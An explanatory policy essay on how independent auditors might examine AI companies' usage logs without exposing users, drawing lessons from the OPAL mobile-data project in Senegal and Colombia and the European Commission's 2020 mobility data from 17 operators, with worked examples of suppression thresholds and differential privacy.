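# Mobile-data collaboratives as a model for auditing AI usage logs without exposing users

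## What mobile operators and AI companies record, and how aggregates protect it

A data collaborative is an arrangement in which a private data holder lets others use its data, or results computed from it, for a public purpose. Some of the best-known examples involve mobile phone operators, which can tell roughly where each of their subscribers is. During the COVID-19 pandemic, operators gave governments statistics on people's movements but kept subscribers' records on their own servers. AI companies now hold data of comparable interest in their usage logs, which record what users and models wrote or did, along with account and time data. Regulators and independent auditors have reasons to examine these logs, such as learning how people misuse a model or whether a company keeps its promises, but users have equally good reasons to want them kept out. This raises the question of whether an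 outsider can check what happens in a company's logs without reading them.

The question is fairly new to AI policy because most AI rules so far apply to model training. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) argues that this leaves a gap, since a system's capabilities increasingly depend on how people run it after training. Ansari also notes that closing the gap by monitoring individual requests would affect users' privacy much more directly than monitoring a training run.

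### Two kinds of record

Here are two invented entries from the same minute of the same morning.

| | Call detail record | AI usage log entry |
|---|---|---|
| Account | subscriber 44-80213 | account u-5117 |
| Time | 14 March 2026, 08:52 | 14 March 2026, 08:52 |
| Event | outgoing call, 94 seconds | one request, one reply, one attached file |
| Other party | number ending 3306 | none |
| Place | cell tower 2210 | rough location from the IP address |
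| Content | none | "My manager at the Leeds depot wants me to sign the attached settlement by Friday. I told HR about the epilepsy in January and the warnings started in February. Should I sign?" |

A call detail record is the entry an operator's system makes for each call, message or data session. Every record has the same few fields, none of which contains what anyone said. But a few weeks of records show where a person sleeps, works and sees a doctor, and whom that person calls afterwards.

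The AI entry has similar bookkeeping fields, but its block of free text creates the privacy risk. In three sentences, the user has disclosed a diagnosis, a legal dispute, an employer's confidential document, and something about a manager who may never have used the product. Real logs can hold much more. Under its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google collects data that include uploaded files and photos, shared screens, material from connected apps, and the steps the model took to reach its answer.

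The difference also affects counting. An operator can make a call detail record less precise by replacing the tower with a district and the minute with an hour, and a short program can then count the phones in that district at nine o'clock. Free text has no such fields, so a person or a model has to read each conversation and assign it to a category before anyone can count the ones about settlement agreements. In practice a language model does the reading, and it will make mistakes. If it mislabels 2% of 10,000 conversations, the count can be off by as many as 200 before any privacy protection is applied.

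### What the AI companies keep, and what is missing

Consumer chats tend to last longest. OpenAI keeps an ordinary ChatGPT conversation until the user deletes it, then schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, with exceptions for legal and security needs and for chats already separated from the account, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. Anthropic applies much the same rule to the consumer versions of its model Claude but keeps some data longer, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. If an automated system flags a chat as a violation of the rules, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. If users allow training on their chats, it may keep de-identified copies for up to five years. Google deletes activity in its Gemini apps after 18 months by default, but chats that human reviewers have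 examined stay for up to three years, even if the user deletes everything.

Records of business traffic are patchier. Much of this traffic arrives through an API, the interface that lets a customer's software send requests to a model. OpenAI keeps API logs for abuse monitoring for up to 30 days by default, and these may contain prompts and responses. Google's *Abuse monitoring* gives a period of 55 days for the Gemini API. On its cloud platform, Google may log prompts to most of its own models only when a classifier finds something suspicious, and it exempts customers who have a master agreement. Anthropic has published two accounts that are hard to reconcile. *How long do you store my organization's data?* says the company deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, while *API and data retention* says it doesn't retain conversation content by default, except for its most capable models.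 An auditor would first have to establish which account describes what Anthropic's servers actually keep.

Under a zero-retention contract, an AI company stores no prompts or responses after returning the answer. These contracts are for business customers, and OpenAI never extended them to consumer ChatGPT plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Even under such a contract, Anthropic may hold flagged material for up to two years, and OpenAI retains images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material. When Google resells OpenAI's models under zero retention, it still records response times and token counts (a measure of how much text went in and out), according to Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*. An outsider could learn from these records how much a customer used a model,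 but not what the customer used it for.

In 2026 the companies and their customers disagreed over data retention. In June Anthropic began to require 30 days of retention for its most capable models. Its *Covered Models* says this is because some misuse only becomes visible across many requests. In August OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which can keep conversations on infrastructure that the customer controls (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). Automated systems look for patterns across the conversations, and OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert. Two weeks later Anthropic followed with a similar design, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it says it built with more than 100 customers (*Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, 2026). That system reached public beta in November. Pogorelec (2026) reported in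 *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that its alerts contain no prompts or responses and that no one at Anthropic or the cloud provider can review the conversations.

A mobile operator keeps its subscribers' records in one place, so an auditor can get them from a single source. An AI company's traffic is increasingly spread across its own servers, those of cloud firms that resell its models, and customers' own storage. This is good for customers' privacy but weakens the comparison with telephony. An auditor who queries only the AI company would see consumer chats fairly well but business use only in fragments. Much of the autonomous agent work that worries regulators is presumably business use.

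Deletion schedules also skew the records that remain. Suppose an auditor asks in September what share of API conversations in May involved fraud. The company may still have the flagged conversations, because it keeps those longer, but it has deleted the ordinary ones. Nobody can compute the share unless the company saved a total count of conversations at the time.

### Four things that can leave a company

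The data a company shares determines how much outsiders can learn and how much users could be harmed. A *raw record* is data about one person or one conversation. If the company shares raw records with names attached, users' privacy depends entirely on the recipient's good conduct.

Removing names from phone records helps less than people tend to expect. *On the privacy-conscientious use of mobile phone data* (de Montjoye, Gambs and colleagues, 2018) cites a test on the records of 1.5 million people, in which four approximate places and times were enough to single out a person 95% of the time. Anyone who knows roughly where a colleague was on four occasions could therefore find all of that colleague's recorded movements. Linking a record back to a particular person after the names have been removed is called re-identification. Operators have still released such records under contract. Orange,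 a French operator, gave sampled and slightly coarsened data to selected research teams for its D4D challenges. But an operator has no technical control over a copy once it has released it. Text is probably easier to re-identify than phone records, since any colleague of the person who wrote the message about the Leeds depot would recognise the writer even without an account number.

An *aggregate* is a count, share or summary computed over many people. Statistics Netherlands has published tourism figures from phone data, and Flowminder, a foundation that analyses such data for humanitarian work, released maps of population flows during the fight against Ebola. Both the figures and the maps combine individual trails into totals, which hides each person's movements. The weakness of ready-made aggregates for an audit is that somebody has already chosen what to measure.

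With *query-based access*, an outsider submits a question or program of their choice, the holder's system runs it on the raw records, and only the result leaves. De Montjoye and colleagues call this the question-and-answer model. In their example, someone asks how many people travelled from one city to another between two dates, and the system returns a single number. The holder can check the code before it runs, limit the kinds of answers that come out, and log every question. The same paper describes an intermediate option, remote access, in which approved analysts work on the raw records inside the operator's secure system and take only aggregates away. Flowminder used remote access after the Nepal earthquake. Because the analysts see individual records, this option suits a small number of people whom the operator trusts highly.

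### Thresholds, noise and the privacy budget

An aggregate over three people does little to hide any one of them, so the usual first safeguard is a suppression threshold, the minimum group size below which the holder withholds a result. With a threshold of 10, the system would release "200 users asked about settlement agreements" but not "7 users in this village did". Thresholds are easy to explain and enforce, but someone can still isolate a single person by subtracting one permitted count from another.

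Differential privacy addresses that weakness by adding randomness to each answer. It is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the probability of any published result. Take two datasets, D and D′, which are identical except that one person's data are absent from D′. A randomised procedure M satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε (epsilon) if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

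Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

and the same inequality holds with D and D′ swapped. When ε is 0, the results can't depend on anyone's data, which makes them perfectly private and useless. When ε is 1, e^ε is about 2.72, so no result can be more than 2.72 times as likely with a given person in the data as without. Suppose a snoop starts out thinking it an even bet that a neighbour is in the dataset. After seeing the answer, the snoop can be at most about 73% sure. The guarantee holds whatever else the snoop already knows, which is its main advantage over a threshold.

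Counts are the simplest example. If 200 people asked a model about settlement agreements last week, adding or removing one person changes that count by at most 1. To publish the count at ε = 1, the holder adds a random number drawn from the Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls away exponentially on both sides. The distribution's scale, which sets the spread of the noise, is the largest change one person can cause divided by ε, so here it is 1. The chance that the noise exceeds t in either direction is then e^(−t), which falls to 5% when t is the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. The published figure will therefore be within about 3 of the true count 95% of the time, which is a very small error for a count of 200.

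The same noise distorts small counts more. It can turn a true count of 4 into anything from 1 to 7, and rare events are often the ones that matter for safety. Repeated questions also weaken the protection, because each answer reveals a little more and the epsilons add up. A holder therefore sets a privacy budget, the total epsilon it will allow across all answers from the same data. If a budget of 1 has to cover 20 counts equally, each gets an epsilon of 0.05, the scale of the noise rises to 20, and the count of 200 is accurate only to within about 60. Once the budget runs out, the holder must either stop answering or accept weaker protection. Statisticians, researchers and auditors who query the same logs would share one budget, and someone would have to divide it among them.

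The noise needed to hide a person in a count depends on how much that person can change the count. If one user had 50 of the conversations being counted, hiding that user completely takes 50 times as much noise as hiding a single conversation. Data holders usually avoid this by counting people instead, or by capping how many conversations each person contributes. The same problem arises in phone data with people who make many trips.

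Neither thresholds nor noise protects groups very well. De Montjoye and colleagues warn that statistics about an ethnic or religious minority can expose its members to stigma even if no individual can be singled out. In AI logs, the group could be a company. If 200 of its engineers ask about the same unannounced product, hiding any one engineer's questions does little to hide the product.

### Proving which program ran

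Everything so far assumes that the holder's system does what the holder says it does. A trusted execution environment, which is a hardware-isolated part of a processor, offers some evidence of that. The processor encrypts the environment's memory so that even the machine's administrators can't read it. When a program loads, the processor computes a fingerprint of the code and signs it with a key built in by the chip's manufacturer. An outsider can inspect the agreed program's source code and compare its fingerprint with the signed one. If they match, the outsider knows that the agreed program, with its agreed threshold and noise, is handling the data, provided that the manufacturer is trustworthy and the chip hasn't been compromised. The fingerprint covers only the code, not the input, so it would still match if a company left embarrassing conversations out of the logs it gave the program.

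### Who wants access, and for what

How well this works depends on who is asking. A statistician wants averages and totals, such as the share of conversations about health or how that share changes from month to month. The groups are large, the statistician knows the questions in advance, and an error of 3 in 200 hardly matters. Operators' mobility statistics worked for this kind of use, and AI companies seem able, in principle, to support it too.

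Researchers look for patterns, often without knowing beforehand which ones. They might ask whether people who turn to a chatbot for company come back more often over the following months, or start asking about different things. To find out, they have to follow the same accounts over time and revise the question after seeing the first results, which uses up a privacy budget and conflicts with deletion schedules. Query-based access can support this work if the system allows complex enough questions, though researchers will probably miss being able to read a few examples.

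An auditor is a party independent of the company that checks its claims or conduct, whether or not a regulator appointed it. If a company claims that it blocks nearly all requests for help with cyberattacks, the auditor needs to know how many got through, which may be a handful in millions, and whether the company's classifier correctly identified them as attacks. Averages alone can't show this, and the auditor can't take the company's word that the logs are complete, because the company is the one being audited. De Montjoye and colleagues designed their models for outsiders who need only statistics and expressly excluded uses that require identifiable data on individuals. The models therefore weren't meant for an auditor who has to establish whether a company handled a particular user's conversation as it promised.

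## OPAL: approved algorithms run inside the operator in Senegal and Colombia

Open Algorithms, or OPAL, brought query-based access to two mobile operators, Sonatel in Senegal and Telefónica in Colombia. Outsiders could run only programs from an approved library and received only totals. The pilots began in 2017. In 2026, Anthropic used a similar design to open Claude conversations to outside researchers. OPAL's founders also specified who had to approve a question before it could be run on the operator's machines. Their rules are a useful starting point for thinking about audits, although much of what they planned was never implemented.

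### From data contests to controlled access

The idea for OPAL came out of Orange's D4D challenges, held in 2012 with phone records from Côte d'Ivoire and in 2014 with records from Senegal. Teams used the first set to study transport, local economic development and the spread of disease, and Telecom Italia and Telefónica soon held similar contests. But nobody managed to put any of the projects into practice in Côte d'Ivoire, according to Orange's slides, *Telcos data for development* (2017).

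Contests are also temporary, while a statistics office that publishes quarterly figures needs records every quarter. The usual alternative, a private contract with the operator, was slow and often failed. During the 2014 Ebola outbreak, UN agencies and the GSMA, the operators' trade association, were pressing for access to phone records. Privacy concerns still kept qualified researchers from these records, which might have helped, according to The Innovator's *A New Take On Privacy By Design*.

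*OPAL*, a November 2017 article by de Cordes, de Montjoye and Smoreda, describes two ways an operator could let others use its records while protecting the people in them. It could alter the records until re-identification became impractical, then release them. Or it could keep the records detailed, replace names and numbers with pseudonyms, and control who could compute anything from them. The article favors the second approach, partly because the first had repeatedly failed. People had already re-identified individuals in supposedly anonymous browsing histories from Germany, medical data from Australia and public transport data from Latvia.

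Their other objection to release was that anyone who anonymises a dataset has to guess beforehand what others will use it for. A planner siting a bridge needs data on journeys within one city at rush hour, while a malaria researcher needs data on movements between the regions where the disease is common. Records coarsened to suit the researcher would probably be useless to the planner, but an operator that keeps the detailed records can compute a different table for each.

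Controlled access also suited the operators commercially. De Cordes and colleagues listed as one obstacle to sharing data holders' fear of losing control over how others use their data. If the records stay with the operator, it can end access at any time.

OPAL's technical idea, SafeAnswers, came from MIT. De Montjoye, Shmueli and colleagues (2014) proposed in *openPDS* that each person keep their phone metadata in a personal store, which would answer companies' questions without handing over the data. OPAL applied the same principle to an operator's whole customer base. This meant that the operator, rather than each person, decided who got answers, and its millions of subscribers had at most indirect representation through a local council.

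The founding partners were Orange, Imperial College London, the MIT Media Lab, the World Economic Forum and Data-Pop Alliance, which promotes the use of data in development. Imperial, MIT and the operators worked on the software, while Data-Pop Alliance and the World Economic Forum organised oversight and training. The main intended users were the national statistics offices, ANSD in Senegal and DANE in Colombia. In *OPAL's vision to leverage data for societal development*, Pentland and Letouzé (2017) added the political aim of making the algorithms open so that the public could inspect and challenge them, and of having local people help decide which statistics were worth computing.

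### One request, from proposal to answer

Suppose Senegal's health ministry wants to know how many people are in each district on a weekday evening, so that it can decide where to open clinics. This example and its numbers are invented, but the steps below come from de Cordes and colleagues, with some details from the project's code.

If the library has no suitable algorithm, somebody has to write one as a short Python function that takes one subscriber's records and the request's settings. For population density, the function could look up which cell towers handled the subscriber's calls on a given evening and return the name of a single district. *OPAL Algorithms* (OPAL Project, 2018) requires the code to fit in one file and use no extra software packages, which makes it easier to inspect. Developers can test it on synthetic records, so they don't need to see real ones.

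The algorithm then needs three approvals. Other scientists review the method, as they would for a journal. Engineers certify the code by reading it, running automatic checks, and testing its speed and compliance with the privacy rules. Finally, a local ethics body reviews how the ministry plans to use the results. De Cordes and colleagues thought this step necessary because the technical safeguards don't prevent harm to groups, threats to national security or damage to the operator's business. They wanted the ethics body to include technicians, lawyers, members of civil society and a representative of the operator. They also invited the national privacy authority to sit on the project's local steering committee.

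Once the operator has installed the algorithm, the ministry's analyst can use it by logging in to the platform and setting the area, period and level of detail. The platform checks that the ministry has permission to run this particular algorithm.

The platform then processes the subscribers one at a time, giving each a new temporary pseudonym and running the function in a sandbox, a closed-off environment from which the code can't reach the rest of the system. Because the pseudonyms change on every run, nobody can use them to link results across runs. A function written to leak data could still return a subscriber's movements as its result, so the individual results stay inside the platform too. A separate step adds them up and checks the totals before anything leaves.

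If the function assigns 48,200 subscribers to one district and 6 to another, a platform with a suppression threshold of 10 withholds the second figure. The platform can also add noise. OPAL Project's *Source code for opalalgorithms.core.privacy* provides for a step that makes results differentially private, though it leaves the method and the epsilon to whoever implements it. Each subscriber falls in exactly one district, so removing a subscriber changes a single count by 1. The platform can therefore add noise to every district's count and use epsilon only once. At an epsilon of 0.1, the scale of the noise is 10 and 95% of the counts land within about 30 of the true figure, which makes no practical difference to 48,200. If the ministry asks again about the following evening, the platform has to use another 0.1 of epsilon, because the same subscribers are in both tables.

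Finally, the platform records the query and digitally signs the result, so the ministry can show where its figures came from. De Cordes and colleagues planned for several years of records from 10 million customers, with answers to the most common questions computed in advance.

Processing one subscriber at a time is good for privacy but limits what analysts can learn. The function can't compare two subscribers' movements directly, so it couldn't find a group of phones that always travel together. This hardly matters for measuring population density, but it would matter a lot to an auditor looking for one operation that spreads its misuse of an AI model over many accounts.

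### How much protection the layers gave

In *Moving beyond de-identification will allow us to find a balance*, an interview by Vallet (2019) for the French data protection authority, de Montjoye and his Imperial colleague Andrea Gadotti accepted that an analyst could still single someone out by combining permitted answers. They said that building a useful system that resists every such attack was an open research question. De Montjoye was less cautious in his comments to The Innovator, which reported the view that OPAL's platform ensured re-identification would not be a problem.

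OPAL combined several partial defences. The technical ones were noise, refusal of risky queries, auditing and a cap on the number of queries an analyst could send. An ethics board also vetted partners and algorithms, and staff logged and monitored every query. *OPAL* (Oehmichen, Jain and colleagues, 2019) presents the system to engineers in these terms, with population density as the worked example. *Beyond de-identification* (Gadotti, 2022) compares this approach to "defense in depth", the computer security practice of placing several imperfect barriers in an attacker's way.

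This layered approach is practical because an operator can cap queries and vet users straight away. Gadotti found that organisations had struggled to apply differential privacy, and often either set epsilon so high that it guaranteed little or did without differential privacy altogether. But an operator that publishes its epsilon and keeps to its privacy budget can tell subscribers the most that any analyst could learn about them. Layers provide no such limit, so an operator relying on them can only say that an attack would be difficult, and has to revise that judgement whenever someone finds a better attack.

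The human layers of protection also depend on knowing who the users are. OPAL's users were a handful of public bodies, charities and universities that had signed contracts and had reputations to lose. With so few users, vetting and logging probably provided much of the protection. They would provide less if an AI company opened its logs to hundreds of researchers.

### What the pilots delivered

The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, a network of governments, companies and charities, and a World Bank trust fund gave OPAL a $250,000 seed grant. The French development agency, AFD, then provided €1.5 million for Senegal and Colombia. The seed grant paid for a study of what potential users wanted. Ricard (2018), in *Open Algorithms*, counted 46 proposed uses in Senegal, many in health, employment, education and farming, and 40 in Colombia, where transport and the aftermath of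 the civil conflict were common themes. People in both countries worried about privacy, and those in Senegal also doubted the project's neutrality.

The first version did much less than the design called for. In May 2018, OPAL Project (2018) described an isolated server on Sonatel's premises with a simple interface by Orange Labs. Testers could view population densities, call volumes and migration, all calculated in advance from 2013 records, but they were not yet sending code to the data. The project called this a temporary solution.

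A fuller version of OPAL followed. By the end of 2018, the pilots had made two years of call detail records available in Senegal and three in Colombia, according to the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data's *OPAL Case Study*. The operators had built demonstration versions with three algorithms. The platform worked end to end on real Senegalese data but was still undergoing security tests. The data protection authorities had given their approval, and both countries had set up ethics councils.

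Telefónica presented the Colombian system in October 2018. Digital Watch's *The open algorithms (OPAL) project* (2018) describes a portal where users could query the data with only two algorithms, one that estimated where people lived and one that measured their presence in an area. The user chose an algorithm, an area and a period, and got back a map of the population or a table of movements between places. Researchers could also connect their own software to the portal.

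Six organisations in Senegal and five in Colombia signed up as testers. The group in Senegal included the statistics office, AFD, the Politecnico di Milano and IPAR, a research group on farming and rural life. IPAR wanted to map weekly markets to learn how people travelled to them and what it cost them. In Colombia, the peace foundation FIP hoped to estimate how many people the conflict had displaced, see where small-scale drug dealing moved after the police cleared a district of Bogotá, and identify the prisons from which inmates were running telephone extortion.

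These were plans, and there is little evidence that anyone acted on OPAL's figures. The most likely case is the Colombian census. Sandra Moreno of DANE told the October audience that the office had used mobile phone data to learn people's daily routines and had organised the census around them, but also called OPAL's use for official statistics experimental. The Global Partnership placed the project at the stage of developing solutions and hoped to document its effect on decisions in a later study. Almost a year afterwards, the goal in Hewlett Foundation's *King Baudouin Foundation* (2019), a $250,000 grant to OPAL's institutional host, was still to move "beyond testing and piloting" to specific government decisions.

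Some of the delay came from contracting and staffing rather than software. Sonatel's contract with IPAR took a long time because neither side had made one like it before. In Colombia, Ricard reported, the team had too few staff to keep up momentum after its first workshop. The founders wanted at least $2 million for a two-year second phase starting in 2019, and hoped to reach ten countries by 2025 and to include banks, insurers and hospitals.

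### Haiti, and floods in Senegal

Instead, in early 2020, the founders asked Flowminder to take over the work with mobile operators. Flowminder's *OPAL programme* kept the idea of national oversight committees but replaced the platform with Flowminder's own software, FlowKit. FlowKit is a free, open-source toolkit that runs behind the operator's firewall and turns call detail records into aggregates. According to Flowminder, it was already in use at four operators, in Haiti, Ghana, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Namibia, and at Mozambique's telecom regulator. It was also fairly easy to adopt. GSMA (2022) reported that staff at Digicel Haiti had downloaded a demonstration version and installed it in their data centre without help.

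The handover came just as COVID-19 was spreading, but OPAL's original platform seems to have played no part in the response. The code OPAL Project published for it dates from 20 February 2020, three weeks before the World Health Organization called the outbreak a pandemic. Neither the founders nor Flowminder has described a pandemic analysis that ran on it. The one connection is Flowminder's plan to offer three months of Haitian mobility data from the pandemic as the free part of its new service, which would have helped people study the period afterwards. Some operators ran outsiders' code during the emergency, but under separate programmes.

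The Haitian service did go ahead, and Flowminder's *Discover our data, dashboards & tools* lists a platform with estimates of where people in Haiti live and move, from 2020 to the present. Flowminder updated the methodology in March 2026. Flowminder (2026) explains that the estimates of residents and relocations cover the whole population, not only Digicel's customers, because analysts scale them up with surveys and existing population figures. Analysts also have to watch for changes in phone use, because people who start using their phones more can appear in the raw counts to be travelling more. Flowminder's *Introducing Haiti's Mobility Dashboard for Social Good* marks the indicators of presence and movement as experimental and recommends them only for training and trials.

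Haiti's well-run platform is therefore the clearest result of the OPAL programme, but it differs from what the founders designed. Visitors choose among aggregate indicators that Flowminder has already calculated from Digicel's records, rather than running queries on those records.

Data-Pop Alliance kept the OPAL name for a project on flooding in Senegal. The UN's World Food Programme chose it from 379 applications as one of four early-stage projects to support, and gave it $130,000. Data-Pop Alliance planned to combine Sonatel's call detail records with satellite images, surveys and official statistics, and to have a first version running by the end of 2024. Users would ask questions through a generative AI interface.

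Data-Pop Alliance's *OPAL for Public Data and Good* now presents OPAL as a system for coordinating relief work. It is meant to forecast where floods will strike, alert residents, and help officials decide where to place pumps or send cash. Data-Pop Alliance still describes only this pilot's aims and has given no figures for floods forecast or people warned. Phone records, OPAL's sole focus in 2017, are at most one input among several in this pilot.

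### Who controlled the answers

In principle a query could fail at several points, but the operator had the final say. It chose which of the approved algorithms to run, and de Cordes and colleagues stressed that it could cut off all access in case of political instability or armed conflict. This is a sensible protection for subscribers, because a government hunting for protesters could do real damage with just an hourly density map. But the same power would let an AI company refuse any question with an embarrassing answer, and an auditor could do little unless a law required the company to respond.

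The authority of the ethics council is less clear. De Cordes and colleagues made its assessment a condition for installing an algorithm, but Data-Pop Alliance's *The CODE for Building Participatory and Ethical Data Projects*, which uses the council's acronym, describes the members' role as advisory and "not legally binding". Each council had 10 to 12 organisations, which met every quarter and served for a year without pay. They also signed a non-disclosure agreement, so an outvoted member might not have been free to say so in public. Independence was also a problem in Colombia, where FIP, the foundation that wanted to study extortion from prisons, was both a tester and a member of the council.

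Advice can still change a project. Data-Pop Alliance later set up similar councils in Mexico City, Bogotá and São Paulo for a study of domestic violence. The researchers had planned to map the neighbourhoods with the most reports, but they changed the plan after council members warned that the maps would stigmatise residents. The advice worked because the team wanted to listen. An AI company under investigation would have less reason to listen, so a council that oversees audits would probably need the power both to block questions and to approve them over the company's objection.

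AFD was both the main funder of the pilots and one of the testers. Orange, which helped design OPAL, already sold statistics on population movements through its commercial service Flux Vision, and De Cordes and colleagues told data holders that they could earn money from OPAL too. In Colombia, Telefónica gave governments free access and was looking into charging companies. Flowminder later planned to charge for recent data in Haiti while giving older data away. Fees may be the only way to keep such a service running once the grants run out, but they are a poor fit for an audit because auditors usually need the most recent logs, and a company that sells access has a reason to keep its customers happy.

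Users also had to trust that the operator's server was running the published code. They could read that code, but they couldn't confirm which version was running because OPAL relied on signatures rather than trusted hardware. Users could tell from the signature that a result came from the platform, but not whether the platform had all the records or whether anyone had changed them beforehand. In October 2018, an audience member also pointed out that one operator's customers are only part of a country's population.

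A statistics office can accept this because Sonatel had no obvious reason to misreport how many people were in a district, and ANSD could compare the figures with its own census. An AI company questioned about its own conduct may have a reason to misreport, and an auditor has no census of conversations to check its answers against.

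## The European Commission and 17 competing mobile operators in 2020

OPAL worked with a single operator in each country. In spring 2020 the European Commission, the EU's executive, wanted figures on people's movements across the EU, where many operators compete for the same customers. On 23 March, in a call with eight company leaders and the GSMA, internal market commissioner Thierry Breton suggested building a large anonymised database, according to Agence Europe's *COVID-19, Commission proposes to involve telecommunications operators*. The Commission sent its formal request on 8 April.

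Operators took part voluntarily and without payment. Within a few months, 17 of them were sending data every day, covering 22 member states and Norway. Most also supplied figures going back to February, before the lockdowns. Vespe, Iacus and colleagues ran the project at the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, and give the fullest account of it in *On the use of data from multiple mobile network operators in Europe* (2021). Some operators, they explain, already produced similar tables for national authorities, while others had to develop a process from scratch. To get the project going quickly, the Commission mostly accepted whatever tables the operators had, which left the JRC with 17 sets of figures that didn't match.

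### What the operators sent

Each operator sent origin-destination matrices, which are tables that count movements from each area to every other area during a given period. *Aggregated and anonymised data from mobile network operators*, an article by Benjamins for the operator Telefónica, gives an example entry of 31,357 trips between Madrid and Barcelona on Tuesday 17 March. To produce such counts, the operator removes personal information and unusual cases, groups the records and adds noise.

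Here is an invented matrix for four small areas on one day. The operator withholds every count below its suppression threshold of 20. The numbers in brackets are the true counts, which only the operator can see.

| From | To Alder | To Birch | To Cedar | To Dale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 9,400 | 610 | 48 | withheld (12) |
| Birch | 580 | 4,200 | 36 | withheld (8) |
| Cedar | 51 | 29 | 860 | withheld (4) |
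| Dale | withheld (14) | withheld (8) | withheld (3) | 95 |

The threshold keeps the busy routes but removes every route between Dale, the smallest place, and anywhere else. It is meant to do this because a neighbour might well know who the three people travelling from Dale to Cedar were.

How much a threshold protects people also depends on whether the operator counts trips or people, and whether it applies the threshold before or after scaling the counts. *Heterogeneous impact of a lockdown on inter-municipality mobility* (2020), a separate study using data from the Portuguese operator NOS, describes a threshold of 6 trips. NOS scaled its counts up to represent the whole population before removing those below the threshold. If the scaling factor had been three, two real trips, possibly both made by one person, would have become six and stayed in the table.

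In the Commission's project, unlike in OPAL's design, data left the operators' systems. The operators kept the raw records but sent the matrices to a JRC server, where the Commission's researchers analysed them. The researchers could combine the counts in new ways but couldn't run new queries on the raw records. For instance, they couldn't tell whether the people who left Alder on Friday were the same people who returned on Sunday, because a matrix counts trips without linking those made by the same person.

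Vespe and colleagues considered matrices better than finished indicators because the JRC could design its own statistics and see how it had produced them. One of the article's peer reviewers, a former Telefónica researcher, replied that the operators had already made many decisions before they sent anything, such as how to guess where a customer lived. Similarly, Jansen, Kovacs and colleagues (2021) write in *Guiding principles to maintain public trust* that having operators do all the processing helps protect privacy, but outsiders may wonder how the operators did the work, even if they were following the outsiders' instructions.

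### Why the figures did not match

The operators defined a movement differently. Most recorded one when a phone had stayed in a new area for a minimum "stop time", which ranged from 15 to 60 minutes. Suppose a courier leaves Alder, spends 20 minutes in Birch and then two hours in Cedar. With a stop time of 15 minutes, the operator records two movements, from Alder to Birch and from Birch to Cedar. With 60 minutes, it records one, from Alder to Cedar. A few operators instead assigned each phone to the area where it spent most of a longer window, such as eight hours. If the courier spent the rest of that window in Alder, these operators would record no movement.

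The areas also differed by country. *Mobility Functional Areas and COVID-19 Spread* (Iacus, Santamaria and colleagues, 2021) lists postcodes in Belgium, municipalities in Spain, census areas in Italy and squares of 25 square kilometres in Greece. Some operators used their market share to scale their counts up to the whole population, while others reported only their own customers.

Operators also reported over periods of 1 to 24 hours, and shorter periods don't always give more information. The 48 daily trips from Alder to Cedar average two an hour, so an operator reporting hourly with the same threshold of 20 would probably withhold them all. Splitting the trips by age or sex, as some operators did, has the same effect. Each operator chose its own threshold to suit the size and population of its areas, so one company might have withheld a count that another would have published.

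Another reviewer, who worked for Vodafone and had supplied data to the project, thought the law was partly responsible for the mismatches. National authorities interpreted EU privacy rules differently, and operators weren't always sure how much anonymisation was enough. AI companies would probably produce similar mismatches if a regulator simply asked each of them for its count of "cyberattack requests", because one might count messages and another whole conversations, and each would use its own classifier.

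### Reducing the matrices to a common denominator

The JRC couldn't recover detail that an operator had never sent, so it made the more detailed matrices coarser until they were roughly comparable. It called the result the "common denominator". Iacus, Santamaria and colleagues (2020), in *Human mobility and COVID-19 initial dynamics*, set out the calculation. If M(i, j) is the number of movements from small area i to small area j, then the number from region A to region B is

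C(A, B) = Σ M(i, j), summed over every i in A and every j in B.

The JRC then averaged these totals over a week and grouped them into standard EU statistical regions, whose average population is between 150,000 and 800,000. Austria's 4,789 grid squares became 35 districts, Italy's 8,051 census areas became 110 provinces, and Estonia's 79 municipalities became 5 counties. A health ministry could still compare provinces but could no longer see which town people were leaving, or at what hour.

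The JRC also looked at changes over time instead of absolute numbers, which accounts for differences in market share. If an operator with a quarter of the customers multiplies all its counts by four, the four cancels out when anyone divides this week's figure by last month's. Iacus and colleagues judged relative changes to be usable because each operator's method stayed the same.

A threshold can distort a trend even if nobody changes it. Suppose Alder and Birch form one region, and Cedar and Dale another. The true number of trips from the first region to the second is 48 + 12 + 36 + 8, or 104, but the operator publishes only the 48 and the 36, which total 84. Then a lockdown halves travel on every route. The true total falls to 52, but only the 24 trips from Alder to Cedar are still above the threshold, so the published total drops by 71% instead of 50%. In the same way, an AI company could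 appear to have cut misuse sharply when many of the remaining cases had merely fallen below the threshold.

Missing cells affected the JRC's own research. Its 2020 study modelled how excess deaths in French departments related to travel from Haut-Rhin, an early centre of the outbreak. At best, the model accounted for 52% of the variation between departments. That rose to 92% when the researchers kept only departments where both mobility and excess deaths were above zero. They did this partly because anonymisation had cut some entries to zero. The 92% therefore applies only to departments that already had excess deaths, and is less impressive as a description of France as a whole.

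The JRC did keep the fine detail for one product, its "mobility functional areas", which are groups of places with heavy traffic between them. It linked two places if more than 15% of the movements from one went to the other, then used an algorithm to find clusters of linked places. The method relies on shares, so market size again cancels out. In countries where several operators supplied data, Iacus and colleagues found that the areas were quite similar, which suggests that different companies' data can support the same conclusion.

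These areas were only slightly better than existing borders for tracking the virus. In the week of their largest advantage, they accounted for 92% of the variation in recent Austrian cases, compared with 87% for political districts. After 20 April, the districts did slightly better. The researchers also accepted that travel restrictions are easier to enforce along borders people know.

### Protecting users and operators

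GSMA (2021) announced a letter of intent between the Commission and the operators. The letter limited use of the data to specific COVID-19 purposes, such as measuring the effect of lockdowns, improving models of the epidemic and estimating economic costs. Operators encrypted the matrices before sending them. The detailed matrices had to stay on the JRC's platform, which only a few authorised people could use. Officials in the Commission, the EU's disease control agency and member states could see the coarser results on a separate website. The JRC also limited how long it would keep the data, though Vespe and colleagues don't say how long that was.

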